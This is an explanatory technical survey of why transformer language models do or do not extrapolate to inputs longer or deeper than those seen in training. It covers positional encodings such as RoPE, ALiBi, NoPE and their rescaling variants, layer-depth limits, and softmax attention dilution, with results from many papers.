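# What determines whether transformers extrapolate to longer or deeper inputs

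## What does it mean to extrapolate to longer or deeper inputs?

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all of today's large language models. They train on inputs of limited length and problems of limited difficulty, but users often give them longer inputs or harder problems. Some transformers keep working far past these limits, while others fail just beyond them.

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of each. After training on texts of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters, was tested on retrieving an item planted in filler text. At that stage, it succeeded every time at 4,000 tokens and never at 8,000. A modified version, after some further training on texts of the same length, succeeded every time at 256,000.

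### From tokens to predictions

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

Attention works by matching. At each position i the layer multiplies the vector by learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then scores every position j against position i:

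score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Position i receives the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight. In a language model the sum covers only position i and the positions before it; the rule that blocks later tokens is the causal mask.

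After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, the model adds one token to its input and runs through all its layers again. Each run through the layers is called a pass.

The attention score does not depend on the positions of tokens i and j. Without a mask, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give the same three output vectors in a different order. Designers therefore add a positional encoding, which tells the model the order of its tokens. The causal mask also provides some information about order, since the fifth position attends to five tokens and the five-hundredth to five hundred. Models with no explicit encoding can learn order from this, but *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg,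 Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that they learn it more slowly.

The formulas set no maximum length either. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fixed set of parameters defines a function on sequences of any length, and that it is an open question whether the function is right on long ones. The limit comes from training. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives the two usual reasons: long sequences require more computation and memory, and they are rare. A model's training window is the greatest input length it was trained on. According to Vasylenko and colleagues, developers who want a longer window mostly continue training on longer texts, which extends the window but leaves open what happens beyond it.

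### Longer inputs and deeper problems

Length extrapolation, which many papers call length generalization, is correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. A model trained on sums of 10-digit numbers has extrapolated in length if it correctly adds two 50-digit numbers. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) uses the strictest standard, which requires correct performance on strings of any length after training on strings of bounded length. Most experiments test only up to some multiple of the training window.

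Depth extrapolation means correctly solving problems that need more dependent steps than any in the training data. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) study it in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* using chains of invented facts. The model receives a starting entity and a list of relations, and has to name the entity at the end of the chain. A model trained on chains of up to 5 links has extrapolated in depth if it can follow chains of 10. The input is still short, growing only from six tokens to eleven, but the number of lookups doubles, and each lookup needs the answer to the one before.

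Length and depth can vary separately. Finding a planted item in filler text takes a single lookup however much filler there is. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) varies depth instead, from 0 to 16 links, while keeping every input at 100 tokens. In ordinary tasks, length and depth tend to grow together. Most columns of a 50-digit sum need only their own digits and a carry from nearby, but in 999…9 + 1 the carry has to travel through all fifty.

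Inputs from the same range of lengths and depths as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from outside it are out-of-distribution.

### Why the number of layers sets a limit

A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A step that needs the result of another must therefore happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many such steps a model can perform in sequence. Kohli and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". Early layers retrieve the fact that John Lennon performed the song, and later layers must then retrieve the fact that his spouse was Yoko Ono. If training stored that second fact only in the early layers, the later layers can't retrieve it.

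In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested small models on chains of two, three and four facts. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the length of the chain, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

Following a chain takes fewer layers when its links are given in the input, because every position can find its own link at the same time. In the next layer, each position looks up where its target points and so holds a jump of two links. Each further layer doubles the length of the jump. Sanford and colleagues proved that log₂(k) + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough to follow k links. The models they trained matched this formula, with four layers handling up to 4 links, five up to 8, and six up to 16. This shortcut probably doesn't work for facts stored in the parameters, because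 the entities in the middle of the chain have no positions of their own where the lookups could run in parallel.

Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve certain sequential problems at every length, but it can solve them up to some length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates that a transformer with 32 layers can check strings of up to 107 symbols against any pattern that a machine with finite memory could check, and can decide whether two points are connected in a network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points, which are too high to matter in practice.

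Those figures hold for well-chosen parameters, and training may find much worse ones. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, follow links through lookup tables in its prompt and answer in one pass. With the problem and tables repeated, the model made no errors on two and three links and got over 75% right on four. By Sanford and colleagues' formula, four links need only four layers, and a model of that size surely has many times that number. The layer count limits how many links a model can follow in one pass, but it poorly predicts how many a trained model will follow correctly.

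The limit also applies to a single pass. A model that writes out its intermediate steps feeds each result back into its own input, and a looped transformer runs the same layers several times. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists written steps and a number of layers that grows with the input among the ways to overcome the limit.

### Two rules that fit the same data

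Suppose we train a model to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, using only strings of up to 20 symbols. The rule "the number of 1s is odd" gives the same answer on every training string as the rule "the number of 1s is odd and at most 20", because a string of at most 20 symbols cannot hold more than twenty 1s. Even a training set with all of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 symbols, correctly labeled, would give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

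The two rules begin to disagree past 20 symbols, and the disagreement grows slowly with length. They differ on only one of the 2,097,152 strings of 21 symbols, the string of all 1s, so a test just past the training window would almost certainly have missed the problem. At 40 symbols they disagree on a quarter of all strings. At 200 they disagree on practically half, and a model that had learned the second rule would answer "no" almost every time and score no better than chance.

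So something other than the data must lead the model to favour one rule. Candidates include how position is encoded, how attention behaves, and how the model is trained. One conjecture is that transformers extrapolate on tasks that can be solved by a short program written in a language modelled on transformer operations.

The SmolLM3 experiment shows the same thing in a real language model. Vasylenko and colleagues changed some attention layers to cover only the nearest 4,000 tokens, then trained copies of the modified model further on texts of that length. Every copy scored 100% on retrieval at 4,000 tokens. The copies trained in the ordinary way scored 0% at 8,000, but one trained with dropout still scored 100% at 256,000. Dropout sets random parts of the internal vectors to zero during training, and the researchers applied it at an unusual place in the network. It helped less on a harder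 set of long-text tasks. The dropout copy scored 74% at 4,000 tokens, about nine points below the ordinary copies, then 51% at 8,000 and 26% at 32,000, where the ordinary copies scored 0%.

If any rule is allowed, the 20 in the two-rules argument can be replaced by any larger number, so no finite training window determines the rule. But a particular transformer cannot express every rule. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two fixed-precision transformers, which store each number in a fixed number of bits, agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they agree on all inputs. Complete data up to that length would therefore be enough to determine the rule. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* argues that this length should depend on the complexity of the true rule, with simpler rules needing shorter examples. The 2026 theorem gives no guarantee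 for a model whose training window is shorter than the required length.

### Steady loss and correct answers

Papers on extrapolation measure success in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is prediction loss on long text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that really came next, then

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

and perplexity, the figure that papers usually print, is e raised to this loss. Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023), in *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, defined extrapolation this way: a model has the property if its perplexity on longer inputs stays close to its perplexity at the training length. Buitrago and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, still use a version of the definition, computed position by position.

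The other measure is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right. Arithmetic tasks require it because one wrong digit makes a 50-digit sum wrong.

Loss is averaged over tokens, so a long answer can contain a mistake and still have a low loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at one position, where it gives 0.001, the loss is 0.69 for a 10-token answer but 0.008 for a 1,000-token answer, even though both answers are equally wrong.

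Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that this must happen for a wide class of transformers. Their task is to copy a string of bits. In a long enough string, flipping one bit barely changes the model's output probabilities. So a model that confidently copies 00…00 at every length will, at some length, also output 00…00 for the input 00…01. As the strings grow, the loss on the wrong copy approaches the loss on the correct one. Both a small transformer trained on the task and Google's Gemma 3 4B showed this pattern, though Gemma's results were noisier.

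Loss can also stay steady because most tokens in ordinary text are predictable from the few sentences before them, so a model can ignore everything further back and still predict almost as well. Qin and colleagues argued that the positional encodings which kept perplexity steady did so by making attention behave like a window sliding over nearby tokens. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, found that LLaMA2, with a window of 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models built for long text. Gelberg and colleagues tested a popular method of stretching a model's positional encoding to twice the training window. Perplexity stayed flat, but the model did about as well as one whose input they had cropped to the training length, and neither could retrieve information from far back.

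Loss can also mislead by rising as accuracy improves. Veličković and colleagues trained a model to tell whether the number of 1s is odd on strings of up to 16 bits and saved it at regular intervals. On held-out strings from the training range, lower loss went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the saved version with the best accuracy had one of the worst losses because it made its remaining errors with high confidence, which adds heavily to the loss.

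Loss can still be useful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity does track performance on long-text tasks when researchers compute it only over tokens that depend on distant context.

Exact-match accuracy falls with length even when a model applies the rule as reliably to long inputs as to short ones. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will get 90% of 10-digit answers fully right but only 61% of 50-digit answers. A constant error rate can explain that decline, but not a drop from 100% to zero just past the training window.

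## How does the encoding of position limit length?

When an input is longer than the training window, its positional encoding usually produces values that did not occur in training. The resulting failure depends on the encoding scheme.

### Absolute positions and distance penalties

The simplest scheme learns one vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. GPT-3 worked this way. A model trained on 2,048 positions has no vector for position 2,049, so it can't process a longer input.

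The first transformer, published in 2017, computed its position vectors from waves instead. Entries 2i and 2i+1 of the vector for position p are

sin(p / 10000^(2i/D)) and cos(p / 10000^(2i/D))

where D is the number of entries. The formula works for any p, and its designers speculated that it might let the model extrapolate. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, found that it barely did. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 512 tokens at a time, had a perplexity of 9.7 at that length, 37 at 1,024 tokens and 105 at 2,048.

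Their alternative, ALiBi, has no position vectors. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score that grows with the distance between the two tokens:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m(i − j)

Each layer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called heads, and each head has its own fixed slope m. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. At a slope of 1/2, a token 20 positions back loses 10 points from its attention score, which divides its weight by about 22,000. At 1/256, a token 1,000 positions back keeps 2% of its weight, and one 10,000 positions back keeps almost none.

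An ALiBi model trained on 1,024 tokens improved from a perplexity of 9.16 at that length to 8.92 at 2,048, but in an appendix Press and colleagues attribute the gain to how they cut up the test text. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because little comes before them, and cutting the text into longer pieces leaves fewer such tokens. When they gave every prediction as much preceding text as the input length allowed, a model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 17.98 at 512 and 18.3 at 3,072. Longer inputs did little harm, but the model probably didn't use anything more than 512 tokens back. Gelberg and colleagues later tested an ALiBi model on retrieval at twice its training window, and it succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time.

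The T5 bias, named after a Google model, is a milder version of the same idea. It adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens. All distances past a threshold share one number, so longer inputs need no new ones. In the same test by Press and colleagues, perplexity rose from 17.9 at 512 tokens to only 18.5 at 1,024, but reached 30.8 at 3,072.

### Rotary encoding

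Most large language models of recent years use rotary positional encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair number p turns by

θₚ = b^(−2p/d)

radians per token, where b, the base, is usually 10,000. If a query's pair is (q₁, q₂) and a key's is (k₁, k₂), their contribution to the score at distance Δ = i − j is

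(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos(θₚΔ) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin(θₚΔ)

Both arrows turn at the same speed, so the absolute positions cancel and only the distance remains.

A query with 128 entries has 64 pairs, and pair p takes 2π · b^(2p/d) tokens to make a full turn. The fastest pair turns once in about 6.3 tokens and the slowest in about 54,400. In a training window of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair covers 7.5% of the circle, or 27 degrees. At 8,192 tokens it reaches 54 degrees, and the model was not trained on the second half of that range. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) finds that in LLaMA2, which has these dimensions, only the first 92 of the 128 entries complete at least one turn during training.

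Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, explained how a few unfamiliar degrees of rotation could ruin a model. They treated the attention score as a sum of waves, which training constrains only at distances inside the window. When they fitted such a sum to random points between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048, the curve stayed close to that range inside the window but went beyond 8,000 outside it. Softmax would give a token with such a score practically all the weight, leaving almost none for nearby tokens. This fits their observation that a model with a window of 2,048 can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is at position 2,900. The perplexity of LLaMA 7B rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096.

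The fitted curve shows only what could happen. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes a milder case in trained models that learn their own rotation speeds. The most influential group of pairs learned a wavelength about 2.2 times the length of the training window. Its contribution to the score was negative or near zero at every distance inside the window but turned positive past it, so the model gave more weight to tokens that it had learned to discount. Without correction, these models degraded faster than ordinary RoPE models as inputs grew longer.

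If partial turns are the problem, a smaller base should help. With a base of 500, the slowest pair would complete a turn in about 2,850 tokens, well inside a 4,096-token window. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* reports better extrapolation with smaller bases. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) warns against treating that paper's formula as a hard limit for every model.

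### Bringing the angles back into range

Chen and colleagues' remedy, position interpolation, multiplies every position by L/L′, where L is the training window and L′ the new length. Stretching a window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, for example, moves token 8,000 to position 2,000 and puts neighbouring tokens a quarter of a step apart. RoPE accepts fractional positions, and no angle leaves the trained range. RoPE's waves are also smooth, so an attention score that stays moderate at whole-number distances can't become extreme between them.

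Rescaling the positions alone reduced the perplexity of LLaMA 7B at 8,192 tokens from over 1,000 to below 20. After 1,000 further training steps on long text, a version extended to 32,768 tokens had a perplexity of 6.8 at its full length. Without the rescaling, more than 10,000 steps of further training only extended the usable window from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

Interpolation also slows the fast pairs, which is unnecessary. In a fourfold stretch, the fastest pair turns 14 degrees between neighbouring tokens instead of 57, so the model has more trouble telling close distances apart. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) therefore adjusts each pair according to the number of turns it makes in the training window. Pairs that make less than one turn slow down by the full factor s = L′/L, pairs that make more than 32 turns don't change, and those in between get a mixture of the two. In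 the 128-entry example with a 4,096-token window, 18 pairs slow down fully, 21 don't change and 25 get the mixture. YaRN also multiplies all scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which makes attention more selective.

Peng and colleagues extended LLaMA2's context from 4,096 tokens to 128,000 with 600 more training steps on texts of 64,000 tokens. This is length extrapolation beyond 64,000 tokens, but with s = 32 the last position maps back to 4,096, so the slow pairs used only angles covered by the original training.

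Rescaling helps less without training on long text. When Gelberg and colleagues tested YaRN at twice the training window, it performed about as well as cropping the input. They argue that this limitation is unavoidable. Heads that attend by position, such as one that always picks the previous token, rely on the fast pairs. Heads that match content rely mostly on the slow pairs, because a slow pair gives nearly the same score at any distance. Without rescaling, the slow pairs reach angles on long inputs that did not occur in training. Slowing them changes their angles most at long distances, where the model needs them to match content.

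Angles inside the window can also be poorly trained, because long distances are rare in training. A text of 4,096 tokens contains 4,095 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at distance 4,095. *LaMPE* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) kept the true distances between nearby tokens and squeezed most of the others into a shorter range that depends on the length of the input, without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the full window of Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the model's accuracy at looking up values by their keys from 55% to 93%. A model's stated window may therefore overstate the distances it handles well.

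### Random positions

Another approach is to train the model on large position numbers while keeping the inputs short. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues drew random positions between 1 and 2,048 at each training step and sorted them. Five tokens might get the positions 17, 402, 403, 1,120 and 1,988. The gaps carry no information, so the model has to learn from the order alone.

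The experiments used 15 algorithmic tasks, with training inputs of up to 40 symbols and test inputs of 41 to 500. With an encoding based on distances, random positions raised accuracy at reversing a string from 58% to 95%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy at filling in a missing symbol in a repeated string rose from 54% to 100%. The average gain over all tasks and encodings was 12 percentage points. These figures are from the best of 30 training runs, so a typical run probably did worse.

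The method needs a maximum length set in advance, and if that maximum is very large, any given position will rarely appear in training. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) draws real numbers instead of whole ones and reports better length extrapolation. This version can be combined with wave vectors, RoPE or ALiBi.

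### Why leaving positions out also fails

We could also leave out the encoding, which gives a NoPE model. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues argued for this in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023). They trained models of 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and turning commands into actions. For most tasks, they trained on lengths up to 20, tested on lengths up to 40, and scored by exact match. Nearly all the models were close to perfect at the trained lengths. At longer lengths, NoPE and the T5 bias did best overall, ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE and wave vectors did poorly.

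A NoPE model can compute positions from the causal mask. If a head attends equally to all tokens so far, and the start-of-text marker has the value 1 while every other token has 0, the head's output at position t is 1/t. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer can recover each token's position and that later layers can use this to compute distances.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that the result in NoPE's favour came from a comparison with absolute-position models that were never trained on the higher positions. When training covers all positions, absolute encodings do better than NoPE both in theory and in that paper's experiments. The tests that favoured NoPE also extended only from length 20 to length 40.

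In language models, NoPE tends to fail at longer inputs than RoPE does, but it still fails. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) compared a NoPE model with a RoPE model, each with 1.1 billion parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens. They did about equally well inside the window. Past it, both broke down, but NoPE had the smaller error.

The 1/t example suggests why. At position 4,096, the head's output is half the smallest value it produced in training on 2,048 tokens, and the later layers were never trained on values that small. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) found that trained NoPE models form their own positional encoding, a part of their internal vectors that depends on position. Past the context window, this part also left its trained range, and attention collapsed. Stretching these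 learned position vectors, much as Chen and colleagues stretched RoPE, could extend the window.

NoPE models are also worse language models. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) compares encodings in models of up to a billion parameters. Inside the training window, NoPE had a perplexity of 21.0, against 17.2 to 17.5 for the trained encodings that keep some positional signal. Gelberg and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. All token vectors are then nearly alike, so attention is nearly uniform, and averaging the vectors keeps them similar. Patterns such as "attend to the previous token" therefore get very weak training signals. With RoPE, attention depends on the distance between tokens as soon as training starts.

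### Removing the encoding after training

Gelberg and colleagues' method, DroPE, uses RoPE for most of training and then removes it. A short recalibration phase follows, in which the model trains as usual at the original length but without the encoding. In their first experiment, models with half a billion parameters trained on 14 billion tokens with RoPE and then 2 billion without it, and matched the perplexity of a model that kept RoPE throughout.

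At twice the training window, the DroPE model found the right one of several planted items 42% of the time. A model trained with NoPE from the start reached 36%, the best of three rescaling methods 19%, and unmodified RoPE 0%. When the model had to find several items at once, DroPE scored 28% and NoPE 9%. DroPE did best on both tasks but still failed more often than it succeeded.

The method also works on models that have already been trained. SmolLM, with 360 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens, retrieved a planted item 75% of the time after DroPE and 48% with YaRN. The gain was smaller on LLaMA2 7B, where the average score on three long-text tasks was 26.1 with DroPE, 21.9 with the best rescaling method and 20.0 without modification.

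*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that its developers adopted DroPE for the released model because it had a clear advantage at the longest lengths. They removed RoPE during a phase of training on long texts, so the result doesn't test extrapolation. The model also mixes attention with recurrent layers, which process the text in order and so carry positional information. The developers think this is part of the reason the model works without RoPE.

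### Mixing rotation with no encoding

Many recent designs use RoPE only for short distances. According to *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026), designs such as iRoPE and SWAN-GPT use RoPE in layers that attend only to nearby tokens on long inputs, and no positional encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. The RoPE layers therefore never process long distances, and the other layers can rely on them to track order. Other models, including Kimi-K3, combine a type of recurrent layer with full attention that doesn't use RoPE.

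*Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (Huo and Li, 2026) describes a small model in which six layers attend to the last 256 tokens and two layers without a position encoding attend to all tokens. The six local layers restart the position count every 256 tokens, which gives the wrong distance between tokens on either side of a restart. A token at position 260 gets the number 4 and a token at position 250 keeps the number 250, so a distance of 10 looks like −246. The harmonic version fixes this by making every pair of dimensions complete a whole number of turns in 256 tokens, so that a rotation by −246 steps is the same as a rotation by 10.

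The models were trained on sequences of 768 tokens and tested on sequences of about 16,000. Perplexity was 8.1 with the periodic version and 7.2 with the harmonic one, compared with 20.7 with YaRN and 62.9 with ordinary RoPE in the local layers. Both periodic versions picked the right five-digit key out of eight at least 99% of the time, while ordinary RoPE was close to chance.

The poor result for ordinary RoPE is puzzling. Tokens in a local layer attend to positions at most 255 away, and position affects RoPE scores only through distance, so longer inputs should not introduce new angles in these layers. Huo and Li attribute the result to the growing absolute angles, but those cancel in the score. Rounding errors at large angles or some detail of the implementation seem likelier causes. I trust the general layout, which several larger models share, more than the advantage of periodic positions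 over RoPE in the same layers.

HoPE combines RoPE and NoPE within each head instead of across layers. It keeps RoPE's fast-rotating pairs of dimensions and leaves the slow ones unrotated, so their contribution to the attention score depends on content but not position. Every pair that still rotates has covered its full range of angles during training. In *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, a one-billion-parameter HoPE model with a 4,096-token window kept a perplexity near 19 at positions from 8,000 to 16,000. The best ordinary RoPE model exceeded 450 at those positions, and NoPE was even worse.

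### Four encodings in one architecture

The most informative comparison so far is from November 2026. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues) trained four models of 345 million parameters on 8,000-token inputs and changed only the encoding. All four used the HiLS architecture, in which a token attends to the last 512 tokens and to 32 short chunks of earlier text that the model selects. The HoPE model kept only the pairs that complete a turn within 4,096 tokens.

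The table gives accuracy in percent on three tasks: finding a single planted item, finding the right one among several, and following a chain of variable assignments. Its last column shows HoPE with ordinary full attention.

| Input length | RoPE | NoPE | T5 bias | HoPE | HoPE, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100 / 65 / 53 | 99 / 91 / 77 | 100 / 95 / 81 | 100 / 91 / 73 | 100 / 99 / 54 |
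| 16K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 92 / 66 / 43 | 100 / 90 / 73 | 100 / 85 / 65 | 99 / 92 / 16 |
| 32K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 44 / 16 / 6 | 99 / 88 / 59 | 100 / 89 / 67 | 75 / 4 / 5 |
| 128K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 97 / 64 / 35 | 100 / 88 / 69 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 512K | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 96 / 66 / 27 | 99 / 91 / 52 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

RoPE failed completely at twice the training window, and unfamiliar angles seem to be a large part of the reason. When Hu and colleagues applied YaRN without further training, the RoPE model's retrieval accuracy at 16K rose from 0% to 100% for single items and to 65% when there were several. At 128K it was still 71% and 27%. These results are much better than Gelberg and colleagues got with YaRN, possibly because Hu and colleagues had turned 5% of their training samples into retrieval exercises like those in the test.

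To study the NoPE failure, Hu and colleagues trained small networks to read a token's position from the model's internal vectors. Inside the training window, the networks' error was 47% lower than that of a constant guess for NoPE, but only 15% lower for HoPE. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, NoPE's average accuracy rose from 82% to 89% at 8K but fell from 42% to 1% at 128K. Hu and colleagues call this positional overfitting, meaning that the model comes to rely on absolute positions that are meaningful only inside the window. Nothing in the training data discourages this, because relying on absolute positions helps at every length in the data.

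The evidence for this account is suggestive but thin, because the link between readable positions and poor extrapolation rests on three encodings in one small architecture. If the account is right, DroPE models, which also finish training without an encoding, might develop the same behavior with a long enough final phase.

### What a good encoding does not secure

The last two columns of the table use the same encoding, yet full attention lost nearly all its retrieval accuracy among several items at 32K and all of it at 128K. Two other sparse architectures with HoPE also failed early. One cause is that attention spreads over more tokens as the input grows, and no choice of rotation speeds prevents this. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* reports that full attention with HoPE kept perplexity steady at up to four times the training window, so perplexity can hold steady at about the same multiple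 of the window where retrieval breaks down.

An encoding also doesn't teach the model the right procedure. Ruoss and colleagues used random positions to train models on position numbers far above any they needed in the test. Still, no version got above 53% at telling whether the number of 1s in a string is even or odd, where guessing gives 50%, and the best result on binary addition was 65%. Encodings that mark which digits belong together have worked better for arithmetic, but they build part of the solution into the input.

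## What else fails in attention and training as inputs grow?

A transformer can fail on long inputs even when its positional encoding causes no trouble. Attention spreads more thinly as the number of tokens grows, and long training can overfit a model to the length of its training texts.

### How softmax dilutes attention

Softmax divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens. Suppose that one token is relevant and that its score exceeds the scores of the n − 1 others by g. Its weight is then

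w = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

If the relevant token's attention score is higher than every other token's by g = 8, it gets e^g, or about 2,981, times the weight of each other token. With the same scores, its share of the total weight is 0.75 among 1,000 tokens, 0.23 among 10,000 and 0.03 among 100,000. To keep half of the weight among n tokens, it needs a lead of ln(n − 1), which grows by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in n.

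Any attention weight that doesn't go to the relevant tokens goes to irrelevant ones, whose values then mix into the result. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) studies this effect on a simple task, deciding whether a string of bits starts with a 1. An attention head can do this by a weighted vote in which the first bit has e^g votes and every other bit has one. For strings of n bits, the result is always right only if e^g is greater than n − 1. Ten votes are enough for strings of 10 bits, but the same head would be right on only about 62% of random strings of 1,000 bits. Small transformers that the paper trained on strings of 10 bits did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000.

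Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that dilution must eventually happen. If all the scores in a head lie within a range of width δ, no weight over n tokens can exceed e^δ / n. The width can't grow without limit, because the vocabulary is finite and every attention output is an average of vectors from a bounded region. So for any threshold we choose, every weight in every head falls below it once the input is long enough. The proof assumes softmax attention over the whole input, so it doesn't apply to layers that attend only to nearby tokens. It also excludes ALiBi, whose distance penalties have no upper limit.

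The length at which the problem begins depends on δ, so the theorem alone doesn't determine it. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of Google's Gemma 2B had an average δ of 5.7. A head with that range can give any one token at most 7% of the weight at that length. The widest range was 14.8, which could keep 96% of the weight on one token among 100,000, but only if all the others were at the bottom of the range.

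Veličković and colleagues also trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 54% at 1,024 and 12% at 16,384. They then sharpened the head's attention at test time, by an amount that depended on how spread out it was. This raised accuracy to 58% at 1,024 items and to only 14% at 16,384. Sharpening attention until all the weight goes to the highest-scoring item would lower accuracy, because that item is sometimes the wrong one.

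### Scaling the scores with length

Chiang and Cholak's remedy is to multiply every score by ln n. A lead of c becomes c · ln n, and the weight of the relevant token becomes

w = n^c / (n^c + n − 1)

When c = 1, the weight stays near one half at every length. When c is greater than 1, the weight rises towards 1 as the input grows. If we set c so that the lead is again 8 at 1,000 tokens, the weight is 0.75 at that length, 0.81 at 10,000 tokens and 0.86 at 100,000.

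With this change, the transformers learned the first-symbol task perfectly from every training length, including 10. The gain on real text was smaller. Chiang and Cholak trained English-to-Vietnamese translation models on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Scaling raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no difference when the training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths.

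Chiang and Cholak chose the logarithm for theoretical reasons, but training can also produce it. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, let a model learn a separate score multiplier for each number of tokens from 1 to 1,024, and the learned values closely followed a logarithm plus a constant. Nakanishi then trained 162-million-parameter models on 1,024-token texts with scores multiplied by s · ln n, where n is the number of tokens and each head learns its own s. After Nakanishi raised the RoPE base fiftyfold, without further training on longer texts, the scaled model could still find a seven-digit number in texts about ten times the training length. The unscaled model failed beyond short texts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the new base also raised the unscaled model's loss on short texts.

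Adding a learned constant to the multiplier lowered the training loss but hurt retrieval from long texts. Introducing the scaling late in training, or after training, gave only part of the benefit.

Another remedy replaces softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, used one called entmax, which in their experiments gives a token with score z the weight

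max(0, z/2 − τ)²

where τ is the cutoff that makes the weights add up to 1. A token that leads all others by 2 or more gets the entire weight, however many others there are. The drawback is that the spread of scores tends to grow with length, so entmax may exclude tokens that matter. The full method, ASEntmax, therefore also multiplies the scores by a factor that each head computes from the input and its length.

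The table gives accuracy in percent on two tasks of finding a planted item. The language models had 420 million parameters and were trained on 2,048-token texts.

| Attention | Easier, 4K | Easier, 8K | Easier, 16K | Harder, 4K | Harder, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Softmax with Nakanishi's scaling | 99 | 92 | 75 | 64 | 15 |
| Entmax | 89 | 22 | 1 | 65 | 7 |
| ASEntmax | 100 | 100 | 97 | 83 | 25 |

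On the easier task, exact zeros helped little without scaling. On the harder task, each change alone gave about the same gain at 4K. Combining them worked best, but three quarters of the answers were still wrong at four times the training window.

Smaller models trained on sequences of 64 tokens looked up values by their keys at 65,000 tokens with 95% accuracy when they used ASEntmax, compared with 27% for scaled softmax and 3% for ordinary softmax. But on sorting, every method scored 0% at eight times the training length.

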